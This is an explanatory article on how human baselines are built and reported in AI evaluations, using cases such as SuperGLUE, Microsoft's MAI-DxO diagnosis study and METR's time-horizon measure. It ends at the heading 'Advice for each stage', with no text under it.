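# Rigor and transparency standards for human baselines in AI evaluations

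## What a human baseline is and what can go wrong with one

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a test that an AI system also takes. Researchers collect one because a model's score is hard to interpret alone. A score of 80% on an exam could be poor or excellent, depending on how people do on the same exam. Claims that AI has matched or overtaken humans at a task usually rely on a human baseline.

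A well-known case is SuperGLUE, a benchmark (a standard test that many models take) made of eight English-language tasks, such as answering yes/no questions about a passage or deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The overall score is the average of the eight task scores. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, reported that Microsoft's language model DeBERTa had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE against a human baseline of 89.8. It also noted that the model had overtaken people on the average but not on every task.

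Before concluding even that much, a reader would need to know who the humans were, how many took part, what instructions and pay they received, and how their separate answers became a single score of 89.8. The reader would also need to know how much that score would have changed with other people or other questions, because the gap is half a point and a small change could close it.

Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and seven coauthors argue in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, that existing baselines are too weak and too poorly documented for the comparisons people draw from them. They support this with a review of 115 baselines and offer recommendations and a reporting checklist.

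### What a baseline is not

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends establishing a human baseline by giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. People who take the test for this purpose are called baseliners.

Human raters do a different job from baseliners. When three microbiologists grade a model's answers, their grades measure the model's performance and don't show how well the microbiologists would have answered. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how developers should describe chemical and biological tests in model reports, the documents that cover a model and its test results. It has separate groups of items for graders (their qualifications, how far they agree with each other) and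 for baseliners.

Uplift studies are easier to confuse with baselines because they also measure human performance, but their purpose is to measure how much access to AI helps people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual design, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare the groups. The result is a difference between two groups of people. The model never takes the test alone, so the group without AI is not a baseline for the model's own performance. A model could outscore experts on a written exam and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. The same guidelines point out that many capability thresholds refer to human or expert performance without specifying whether those humans have AI assistance, which leaves it unclear what sort of baseline would show whether a model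 has reached the threshold.

### Four choices behind every baseline

Anyone who builds a human baseline decides whom to sample, under what conditions to test them, which summary of the scores to report, and how to state the uncertainty. A bad decision can add noise, which makes the score vary randomly when the study is repeated, or it can shift the score in the same direction every time. Testing more people reduces noise but does not correct a shift.

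**Who is sampled.** The reference population is the group that the baseliners are supposed to represent. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but a test of virology knowledge might call for practising virologists. Sampling too few people from the right population makes the baseline noisy, while sampling from the wrong population makes it too high or too low, depending on who is sampled.

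GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, shows the size this can reach. One of its tasks, CoLA, asks whether sentences are grammatical. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers, who scored 66.4 on the task's correlation scale. An earlier study with linguistics PhD students had found 71.3. A leading model of the time scored 65.4, so it was one point behind "humans" or six points behind, depending on which humans. (The two studies also used different samples of sentences, so expertise may not account for all of the difference, though Nangia and Bowman think it is the reason.)

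The word "human" can hide who was tested, even when the choice of participants was reasonable. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) takes its human baseline from 300 senior medical students in Shandong who had completed formal psychiatry training. The paper openly calls this a medical-student reference, but a reader who saw only the phrase "above the human baseline" would probably picture psychiatrists.

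A shift commonly comes from using a convenience sample, a group of participants chosen because they were easy to reach. *PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI agents play a persona, recruited 63 people by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in further participants. The researchers recruited in five waves and stopped once the averages had settled. This is decent evidence that the noise was small but no evidence about the shift, and the researchers concede that the recruitment method still limits how representative the sample is.

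**Under what test conditions.** Test conditions are the questions, instructions, time, tools and incentives that the people or the model get. Problems here usually lower the human score, because people who rush, misread the instructions or don't much care will score below their ability. On another GLUE task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, Nangia and Bowman's workers reached 80.4% accuracy and BERT, a Google language model, reached 89.3%. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled examples, while the workers had seen 20, along with short instructions that Nangia and Bowman found hard to write because the labels followed no simple rule. Some of the nine-point gap may be due to the workers having had less practice.

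Low pay may also lower a human baseline. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of human baselines in language understanding, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) note that workers on ReCoRD, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. They suggest that this could be one reason models beat people on that task by a wide margin, but they did not rerun it at a higher wage.

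Test conditions can also raise a baseline, for example if people may search the internet and the model may not, or if experts answer only the questions in their own specialty. Giving people a random subset of the questions is a smaller problem because it only adds noise. Which error matters more depends on how the result is used. A baseline that is too low makes claims about a model's capability too strong. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in a test for dangerous capabilities, it leads evaluators to overstate the risk.

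A human baseline depends on how individual answers are combined. Suppose five people each answer 80% of the questions correctly, so their average score is 80%. If their mistakes are independent, taking the majority answer to each question raises the score to about 94%, a gain of 14 points from the same set of answers, because the majority is right whenever at least three people are. In practice, people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is smaller, but voting still raises the score.

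Reporting the best person's score also raises the baseline, and this score tends to increase with the size of the sample. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 15, the best of five people will score about 87 on average and the best of ten about 93. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the sample maximum but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They prefer to report the percentage of people the system outperforms, which avoids representing everyone with a single score.

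Some papers summarize human performance in less familiar ways. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 online participants on problems in small simulated worlds, with 20 attempts at each problem. It defines "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each problem, combined into one imaginary participant. The reasoning is that low scores often reflected low effort, and that this figure better represents an average engaged person. That may be right, but choosing a percentile is still a judgment about how much poor performance to disregard, and the 50th-percentile score on the same data could only be the same or lower.

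**With what uncertainty.** Omitting the uncertainty leaves the baseline itself unchanged, but readers can't tell a real gap between human and AI performance from one caused by chance in sampling.

### Confidence intervals and power calculations

Imagine a test on which five baseliners average 70, with a standard deviation of 15. A model scores 80. Has it beaten people?

A confidence interval is a range, computed from a sample, that shows how uncertain an estimate is. For an average it is

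mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people, and t is a multiplier that depends on n and on the level of confidence. The quantity s/√n, the standard error, is roughly how far the average would wander from one sample of this size to the next. With five people it is 15/√5, or 6.7, and t for 95% confidence is 2.78. The interval runs from about 51 to 89. The model's 80 falls well inside, so these data are compatible with an average person who is better than the model.

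With fifty people and the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error drops to 2.1 and t to 2.01. The interval is now about 66 to 74, which excludes the model's score of 80. Having ten times as many baseliners makes a previously inconclusive comparison fairly clear.

A confidence interval is easy to misread in two ways. First, the "95%" describes the procedure. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average of the population they sampled from. If they sampled fifty students when they wanted professionals, they will get a narrow interval around the wrong number. Second, the interval concerns the average, not individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people would still score above 80, so it would be fair to describe this model as "better than the average person" but not as "better than people".

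It is better to find out how many baseliners are needed before recruiting them. A power calculation gives the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. For a 10-point gap, with a standard deviation of 15:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 18

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the "power"). The formula uses a normal approximation, and the exact answer for samples this small is closer to 20. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims in uplift trials. Using that rate here replaces 1.96 with 2.81 and raises the required sample to about 30 people.

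The size of the gap matters far more than either refinement, because the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Detecting a 5-point gap takes 71 people, while detecting a half-point gap, like the one on SuperGLUE, would take about 7,000 if people varied as much as in this invented example.

All of this treats the model's score as fixed and ignores variation between questions, and both simplifications matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a different draw would change the score even if the test-taker stayed the same. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share answered correctly and n is now the number of questions. A model that gets 80 out of 100 right has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% interval from about 72 to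 88. Recruiting more baseliners does not narrow this interval.

More questions make a gap easier to detect, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many a test needs to detect a given gap at 80% power. Comparing two test-takers question by question on the same test also helps. Miller shows that this cancels part of the noise when the same questions are hard for both. In one worked case, with a correlation of 0.5 between two models, the variance falls by a third. The reduction would be smaller if the questions that are hard for a person and for a model overlap less than those that are hard for two models, which may be the case.

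### The 89.8 again

For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) took the human scores for four of the eight tasks from earlier papers. For the other four, they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at an average of $23.75 an hour, had them practise on up to 30 examples, and kept those who scored at or above the median in practice. These workers then answered 100 random test questions on each of three tasks and the full test set on the fourth, which was small. Five workers answered each question, and the majority vote counted.

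Keeping the better half of the workers and letting them vote raises the baseline above what a typical worker would score alone, while the low pay on ReCoRD probably lowers it. The figure for the word-sense task is an average of individual scores, as Declerck and colleagues report, while most of the others come from votes. The baseline of 89.8 therefore combines individual and group scores, and it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low for any particular group of people.

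The noise is easier to estimate, although Wang and colleagues give no interval. On BoolQ, the yes/no question task, people scored 89.0 on 100 of the 3,245 questions. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval from about 83 to 95. BoolQ counts for one eighth of the overall score, so even if the other seven figures were exact, the overall human score of 89.8 would be uncertain by about 0.8 points in either direction, which is more than DeBERTa's lead of 0.5. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and that without better comparisons nobody could claim the opposite either.

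## What reviews of published baselines and model reports found

SuperGLUE alone can't show whether its weaknesses are common. To find out, Wei, Paskov and their coauthors reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist. They based the checklist on their framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, which draws on AI evaluation research and on measurement theory, the study of what makes a test score meaningful.

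This account of their review relies on the paper's abstract and on later works that cite it. These sources name the faults but not how often each occurred. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the review documented small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing uncertainty estimates. Kevin Wei also coauthored that paper, so it is a good guide to what the reviewers think they found but does not independently confirm it. McCaslin and colleagues cite the review throughout their reporting standard, including for the point that researchers sometimes shorten a test for the human participants to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare.

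### Who the humans were

Small samples are also a problem outside language modelling. A 2025 review of cancer research, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, selected 56 studies, 41 of which compared a model with clinicians. These comparisons used an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. A confidence interval can't be calculated from one clinician's score, and with twelve clinicians it can still be wide. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval would extend about 9.5 points on either side of the twelve clinicians' average, so a model could score eight points above that average and still be no better than the average clinician.

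Readers can discount a small sample if the paper reports its size. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of papers from language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025, found that 23% did not report how many people took part in their human evaluations, 29% gave no demographic information about them, and 65% did not name a recruitment platform. No paper used a power calculation to choose its sample size. These participants were grading AI output, so the figures are not rates for human baselines. But recruiting raters is similar to recruiting baseliners, and the same research community often does both, so it would be a little surprising if reporting were much better for one than for the other.

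McCaslin and colleagues, again citing Wei and coauthors, point to a related problem in model reports, which sometimes claim that a model scores "above human average" without clearly stating how expert those humans were. Even the word "expert" is imprecise. A microbiologist and a virologist are both experts in biology but might perform very differently on a test about growing viruses.

### Different tests for people and models

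Tedeschi, Bos, Declerck and colleagues examined the human baselines for two language-understanding benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. In SQuAD, the reader picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. By 2023 the best systems scored above the human baseline on six of ten SuperGLUE datasets (the eight scored tasks and two diagnostic sets) and on both versions of SQuAD. Tedeschi and colleagues say the most glaring problem is that people and systems mostly took different tests. People answered only 300 of the 1,400 questions on the word-sense task, and 500 of 3,000 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

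Using a random subset is probably less serious than it sounds, because it only adds noise, which can cast doubt on a human lead as easily as on a model's. People scored 80.0 on the word-sense task, and the best of the five leading systems scored 77.7. With 300 questions, Miller's formula gives the human score a standard error of 2.3 points, equal to their lead.

Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem because they can lower the human score every time. One reading-comprehension question in SuperGLUE asks what factors change the motion of a moving object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful person will mark both the same way and lose a point. A system trained on many examples from the same source may do better because it can learn accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions. Tedeschi and colleagues found several such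 errors, but they looked only at tasks where people had scored suspiciously low. Their examples show that wrong answer keys could explain some low human scores, but not how common such errors are across the benchmark.

SQuAD's first version had a different flaw. Its creators collected at least three people's answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt, and marked it against the others. If two people chose slightly different but equally reasonable stretches of text, the difference could count as a human error. Tedeschi and colleagues think this probably made the human score too low. The best system led by 8.3 points on that version, and it is hard to say how much of that lead would remain under fairer marking.

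Most of the faults they list put people at a disadvantage or help the systems, so they reject the claims of superhuman performance, but they don't claim that people outperformed the systems.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these reviews that experts did by hand, and it covers benchmarks in general. Its 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. The papers came from six leading conferences, and nearly all were recent. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

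The 16.0% figure covers all comparisons, including those between two models, so it is not the rate for human baselines. Only 32.4% of the papers, or about 144, compared their results with a human baseline. The figure does suggest that researchers who omit the uncertainty from a human baseline are following normal practice in their field, since most researchers omit it from model scores too.

In the same review, Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which here refers to the choice of questions, not of people. The true share may be nearer 39%, because one passage describes the 27.0% as additional to a further 12.3% that used only convenience sampling. A benchmark samples by convenience when its creators take questions from a source already at hand, such as a school exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students sit without a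 calculator, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict how a model does with larger numbers, and a model that matches people on the exam might do worse or better than them when the numbers are harder to work with.

The percentages also depend somewhat on who assessed the papers. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because that agreement is moderate, a difference of a few points between two of the review's figures deserves little attention. Statistical testing would still look uncommon unless the 16.0% figure were far too low.

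### Three model reports from 2025

Model reports, unlike benchmark papers at conferences, usually don't go through peer review, although developers use them to justify decisions about whether a model is safe to release. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) audited the chemical and biological tests in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the criteria of STREAM, a reporting standard they had all helped to write. For most tests, two of them scored the documentation separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

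Reporting was patchy, even within a single document. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The highest count for any test in Gemini's report was 5 of 19.

All three reports included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks the test-taker to troubleshoot problems in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it but no labelled confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores. Readers need both to know whether a model has overtaken virologists.

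Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models instead of a human baseline. The new model was somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, which is of little help in judging whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from existing published studies to the chart, which made the results alarming, or at least interpretable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

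The corrected comparison also has a flaw, which the auditors disclose in their chart's caption. On the virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer to a question, while the model only had to pick the single correct one. The experts' task was much harder, so the comparison favours the model.

Scores from two OpenAI models suggest how much the format can matter. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, drops of 15 and 24 points. Some of the drop may come from the questions, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with a slightly different set. Still, if experts gained about 15 points from the easier format, Gemini's virology result would look much less impressive relative to theirs. Nobody can calculate the effect on experts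 from the models' scores, because the harder format may affect people more or less than it affects models.

Three reports are also a small sample. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were among the most open about this kind of testing, and they warn that reports from spring 2025 may not represent current practice. It seems to them that reporting has become more detailed.

### What a count of faults can show

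A review like this measures how common a fault is. If most papers omit uncertainty intervals, a reader has good reason to look for one before believing a new claim of human-level performance. But the count doesn't show whether a particular conclusion is wrong. A convenience sample of five colleagues might score the same as a representative sample would, and if a model beats them by 40 points, the missing interval probably doesn't matter. A checklist also records what researchers wrote down, which may differ from what they did. A team that recruited its baseliners carefully but didn't describe how gets the same mark as a team that recruited them badly.

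The count also doesn't show the direction of the error. The faults in SQuAD and SuperGLUE mostly made people look worse than they were, as did the mismatch on the virology test. Other common faults make AI look worse than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to audit 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Its criterion about comparisons with people drew on Wei and coauthors. Its main finding is that researchers tend to test outdated models. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. (For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5.) The estimate relies on guessed test dates for most papers, and among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only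 3.52 points.

About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Such a paper could lead readers to underestimate what AI can do even if its human baseline were flawless.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no reliable difference in how outdated the tested models were between papers that reach negative conclusions about AI and papers that reach positive ones (an estimate of −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20). They also state that a result from a model far from the frontier is not necessarily wrong, and that finding out whether it would change requires rerunning the evaluation with a current model. The equivalent for a doubtful human baseline is to rerun the human side of the comparison, with different participants or under better conditions, and see whether the result holds.

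## Comparisons that changed with the treatment of the human participants

In 2025 Microsoft compared MAI-DxO, its AI system for medical diagnosis, with physicians who could not look anything up. In 2026 it also reported scores for physicians who could. Those physicians did better, but MAI-DxO still beat them by a wide margin.

### Physicians without references

For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test from 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests. A language model with access to the full case file replies with the findings. When the test-taker commits to a diagnosis, another language model grades it against the published one from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as correct. MAI-DxO takes this test by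 having a language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis.

The most accurate version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases. The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) said the system's success rate was more than four times higher than the physicians'.

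Chance can't explain a gap this large. The physicians' scores all fell between 0 and 41%, so even with the widest possible spread, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about ten points on either side of their average.

The physicians also saw fewer cases than the AI, working only on the 56 most recent. That made little difference, since a version of MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on the same 56. The physicians made their requests one at a time, while the system could send several at once. Nori and colleagues ran the system both ways and got 83.9% both times.

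The objection to the ban on references is harder to dismiss. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They also had no access to colleagues or textbooks, according to King and Nori. Dominic Ng, a doctor whose objections appeared on the blog New Savanna (2025), called the comparison rigged and likened it to "testing a chef who can't use recipes or taste their food".

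Microsoft imposed the ban partly because the cases are online, so a physician who searched for the symptoms might have found the published answer, or hints in the AI-written summaries that some search engines now show. King and Nori also defend the ban as allowing "a fair comparison to raw human performance". A closed-book test is a reasonable way to compare what physicians and models can do unaided, but it is a poor guide to how often a patient would get the right diagnosis, because a physician with a puzzling case would normally look things up or ask someone.

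The instructions may have lowered the human score too. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, which seems quick for problems this hard. Some may have guessed to move on to the next case. It is hard to know how much this mattered without a comparison group that had different instructions.

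### Physicians with references

Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main result as 83% for MAI-DxO, against 22% to 36% for generalist physicians. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

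References therefore cut the system's advantage from about 3.8 times the physicians' score to about 2.3 times. In news coverage, 박 led with the larger ratio, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, led with "more than twice as accurate". Both figures are correct, but they give readers quite different impressions of the same study.

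The ratio of correct diagnoses also exaggerates how much the references changed. The gap fell from 61 to 47 percentage points, so references closed less than a quarter of it. Without references, the physicians made 4.6 times as many wrong diagnoses as the system, and with references they made 3.8 times as many. Ng was right that the ban made physicians look worse, but it accounts for only a small part of the system's lead.

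Physicians were 14 points more accurate with references than without them, but the references may or may not have caused the difference. Neither Yesil nor 박 reports how physicians ended up in each condition. If Microsoft randomly assigned them, the 14 points can be attributed to the references. If it instead recruited one group later, or gave the two groups different cases, some of the 14 points could come from differences in the people or the cases.

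The original worry about searching applies here too, because some physicians in the second condition might have come across the published case. That would make 36% too high as a measure of their skill. But if the answers had been easy to find, the score would surely have been much higher.

The AI being compared also changed between the two years. The 2025 system's best results used OpenAI's o3, while the best 2026 results used the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. It is therefore better to compare the two human scores from 2026 with each other than with the 2025 score.

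### Specialists and teams

Giving physicians references does not answer the objection that they were the wrong physicians. Of the 21 in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Writing about the 2026 study, 박 relays a point from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they chose generalists because the cases cover so many kinds of disease.

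Recruiting specialists would not be simple. A rheumatologist who attempted all 304 cases would be outside rheumatology most of the time and might do no better than a family doctor. If specialists saw only the cases in their own field, they would score higher, but partly because they would know which field each case belonged to. Knowing the field rules out many diagnoses, and in practice a generalist often has to identify it first.

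A team of generalists and specialists would avoid both problems but cost more. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or a hospital-like team, and they leave the question open. One reason to prefer the team is that MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors, and its most accurate version combines the answers of several panels. But this simulated teamwork accounts for little of its lead over individual physicians, since a single panel scored 81.9% and o3 without a panel scored 78.6%.

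The answer key is also evidence about teams, because it comes from the published cases, in which hospital doctors had often needed several specialists and many tests to reach the diagnosis. A team wouldn't necessarily score 100% on the benchmark, since cases that nobody diagnosed would probably not have become teaching cases. Even so, the answer key is a reason not to call the system's performance "superhuman", as Nori and colleagues do, when the comparison was with individual generalists.

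The *Science* paper's other set of cases, from US emergency admissions, partly answers the objection. 박 reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on them against 47% for physicians, a ratio of 1.7. Compared with the journal cases, the system did about as well and the physicians did much better, as one would expect if the journal cases had put generalists at a particular disadvantage. The 33-point gap is still large, although physicians who specialise in emergency medicine might narrow it.

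Generalists may also be good at recognising when a patient has nothing serious, such as an ordinary sore throat, which is much of a family doctor's work. The journal cases could not measure this. Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients in those cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not show how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could help to measure this.

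### Human time as a measure of difficulty

For MAI-DxO, the human baseline is a score to beat, whereas METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, uses human performance to measure the difficulty of its tasks. Its main statistic, the time horizon, is how long humans take to complete tasks on which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR averages the times of those who succeed and treats the result as the length of the task. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success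 to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₂ t))

Here t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. Longer tasks are harder, so b is negative. The chance of success is 50% when a + b × log₂ t equals zero, or t = 2^(−a/b). An agent with a = 4 and b = −0.5 would have a time horizon of 2⁸, or 256 minutes. Those are minutes of human work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

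Because t is based on how long people take, slower people make the agent look more capable. If everyone took 25% longer on every task, the agent's time horizon would be 25% longer, even though the agent had done the same work.

The choice of baseliners therefore affects models' time horizons. METR compares its baseliners to new hires or freelancers, who know little about a project when they start. People who already knew the project would finish sooner. So would top engineers, such as those at AI companies, according to a METR note by one of the original time horizon paper's main authors. Using either group would shorten the measured task times and lower every model's time horizon.

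### Averages and failed runs

If one person completes a task in 1 hour and another takes 4 hours, the arithmetic mean of their times is 2.5 hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The arithmetic mean is 25% longer in this example, about the same difference that METR estimates for its real data.

Both averages are valid. The geometric mean gives less weight to an unusually slow person and suits a curve based on the logarithm of time. The arithmetic mean is more useful to a manager estimating how many hours of work to pay for. A reader who takes a two-hour time horizon to mean "two hours of paid work" is probably thinking of the arithmetic mean.

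Failed runs are harder to deal with. Suppose a third person works on the same task for 8 hours and gives up. METR drops this run and still records the task as 2 hours long. But if the person failed because 8 hours was too short, the run is evidence that the task would have taken them longer. Even if we count it as exactly 8 hours, the geometric mean of the three times rises to 3.2 hours. Dropping failed runs tends to remove the slowest people, which shortens measured task lengths and lowers the models' time horizons.

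METR says it dropped failed runs because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If someone stopped because of a technical fault, for example, treating the run as evidence of difficulty would make the task look longer than it is. The best solution would be to sort failures by cause, but this requires knowing why each person stopped. Survival analysis, a statistical method for data in which some people never finish, can use the failed runs, but its results would be misleading if the people who stopped early differed from the rest in ways unrelated to the task.

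### How precise a time horizon is

For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The note's author says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its calculations, so a current estimate could differ.

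Using the arithmetic mean would raise the estimate to about 6 hours, a small change compared with the width of that interval. But the interval reflects only noise, so it would not show it if all the human times were too short.

The human data are also sparsest for long tasks, where they are most needed to evaluate the strongest models. Most of METR's longer tasks have no human baseline, a point the note credits to METR's Tom Cunningham. Where it lacks reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times recorded during quality checks. This is understandable, since paying several professionals to spend two days on the same task is expensive, but it means people may never have completed some of the tasks under the conditions the agents face.

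In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would fail half the time. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its time horizon is longer than most or all of the tasks, so the estimate is a guess about tasks that nobody has tested.

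### Baseliners with little reason to finish

METR's time horizon doesn't account for how often people succeed. A writer on an online forum argued in early 2026 that this makes it a poor measure of progress towards human-level ability, and proposed measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners. The writer fitted the same type of curve to the baseliners' results as METR fits to the models' results. The baseliners' estimated chance of success was 50% for 98-minute tasks and about 22% for 16-hour tasks.

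On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the baseliners on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The writer warned against taking the number seriously. It is so large because the model's chance of success declined with task length at nearly the same rate as the people's (b was −0.40 for the model and −0.38 for the people), so the two curves are nearly parallel lines on a logarithmic scale and cross only at a very long task length.

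According to the writer, METR plays down the baseliners' success rates because it thinks they lacked enough incentive. Someone paid to attempt a 16-hour task might reasonably give up after a few hours if finishing brought little extra reward. The writer therefore tried assuming that people with better incentives would succeed on 50% of such tasks instead of 22%. The crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes.

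So the model either outperforms people at every practical length of task or falls behind them after about half an hour, depending on an assumption about motivation. The 50% is hypothetical, and it would take a new group of baseliners with better incentives to find out whether it is realistic. (The 35.9 minutes is also no correction to METR's 4 hours 49 minutes, because the two figures answer different questions.)

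Poor incentives could bias METR's measure in either direction. People who work slowly but finish make tasks look longer and models look more capable. People who give up are left out of the average, and if they would have been slow to finish, their absence makes tasks look shorter. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Why the trend is less sensitive

The METR note offers a more general defence without responding to the forum argument. Its author considers the long-run trend, in which time horizons double every six to seven months, more important than any one model's figure.

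If every human time is too short by the same percentage, every model's time horizon is too low by that percentage, and the doubling time stays the same. Correcting a 25% error would change when models reach a given time horizon by only about two months, because 25% is roughly a third of a doubling.

An error that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time more, but still only slightly. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. Suppose METR's estimates are right for the shortest tasks, the longest take twice as long as estimated, and the error grows steadily in between. The range would then be 14 doublings instead of 13, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 6.5.

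The forum writer's projections also changed little. If people were better motivated, models would overtake them on tasks of every length in late 2026, less than a year later than otherwise projected. This change is much smaller than the one for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, although the projection extends the human curve far beyond any task the baseliners attempted.

Estimates of recent changes in the trend are less certain. Cunningham worries that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its longer tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The calculation above spreads the error over all the tasks, but an error confined to the long ones would mainly affect the newest models.

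## What the paper recommends and how later evaluations compare

Rerunning a human baseline is expensive, so it is better to build it well the first time. Wei, Paskov and their coauthors give advice for each stage of the work. McCaslin and colleagues drew on this advice for the part of STREAM on human baselines, and they credit the paper for most of the reasons below.

### Advice for each stage

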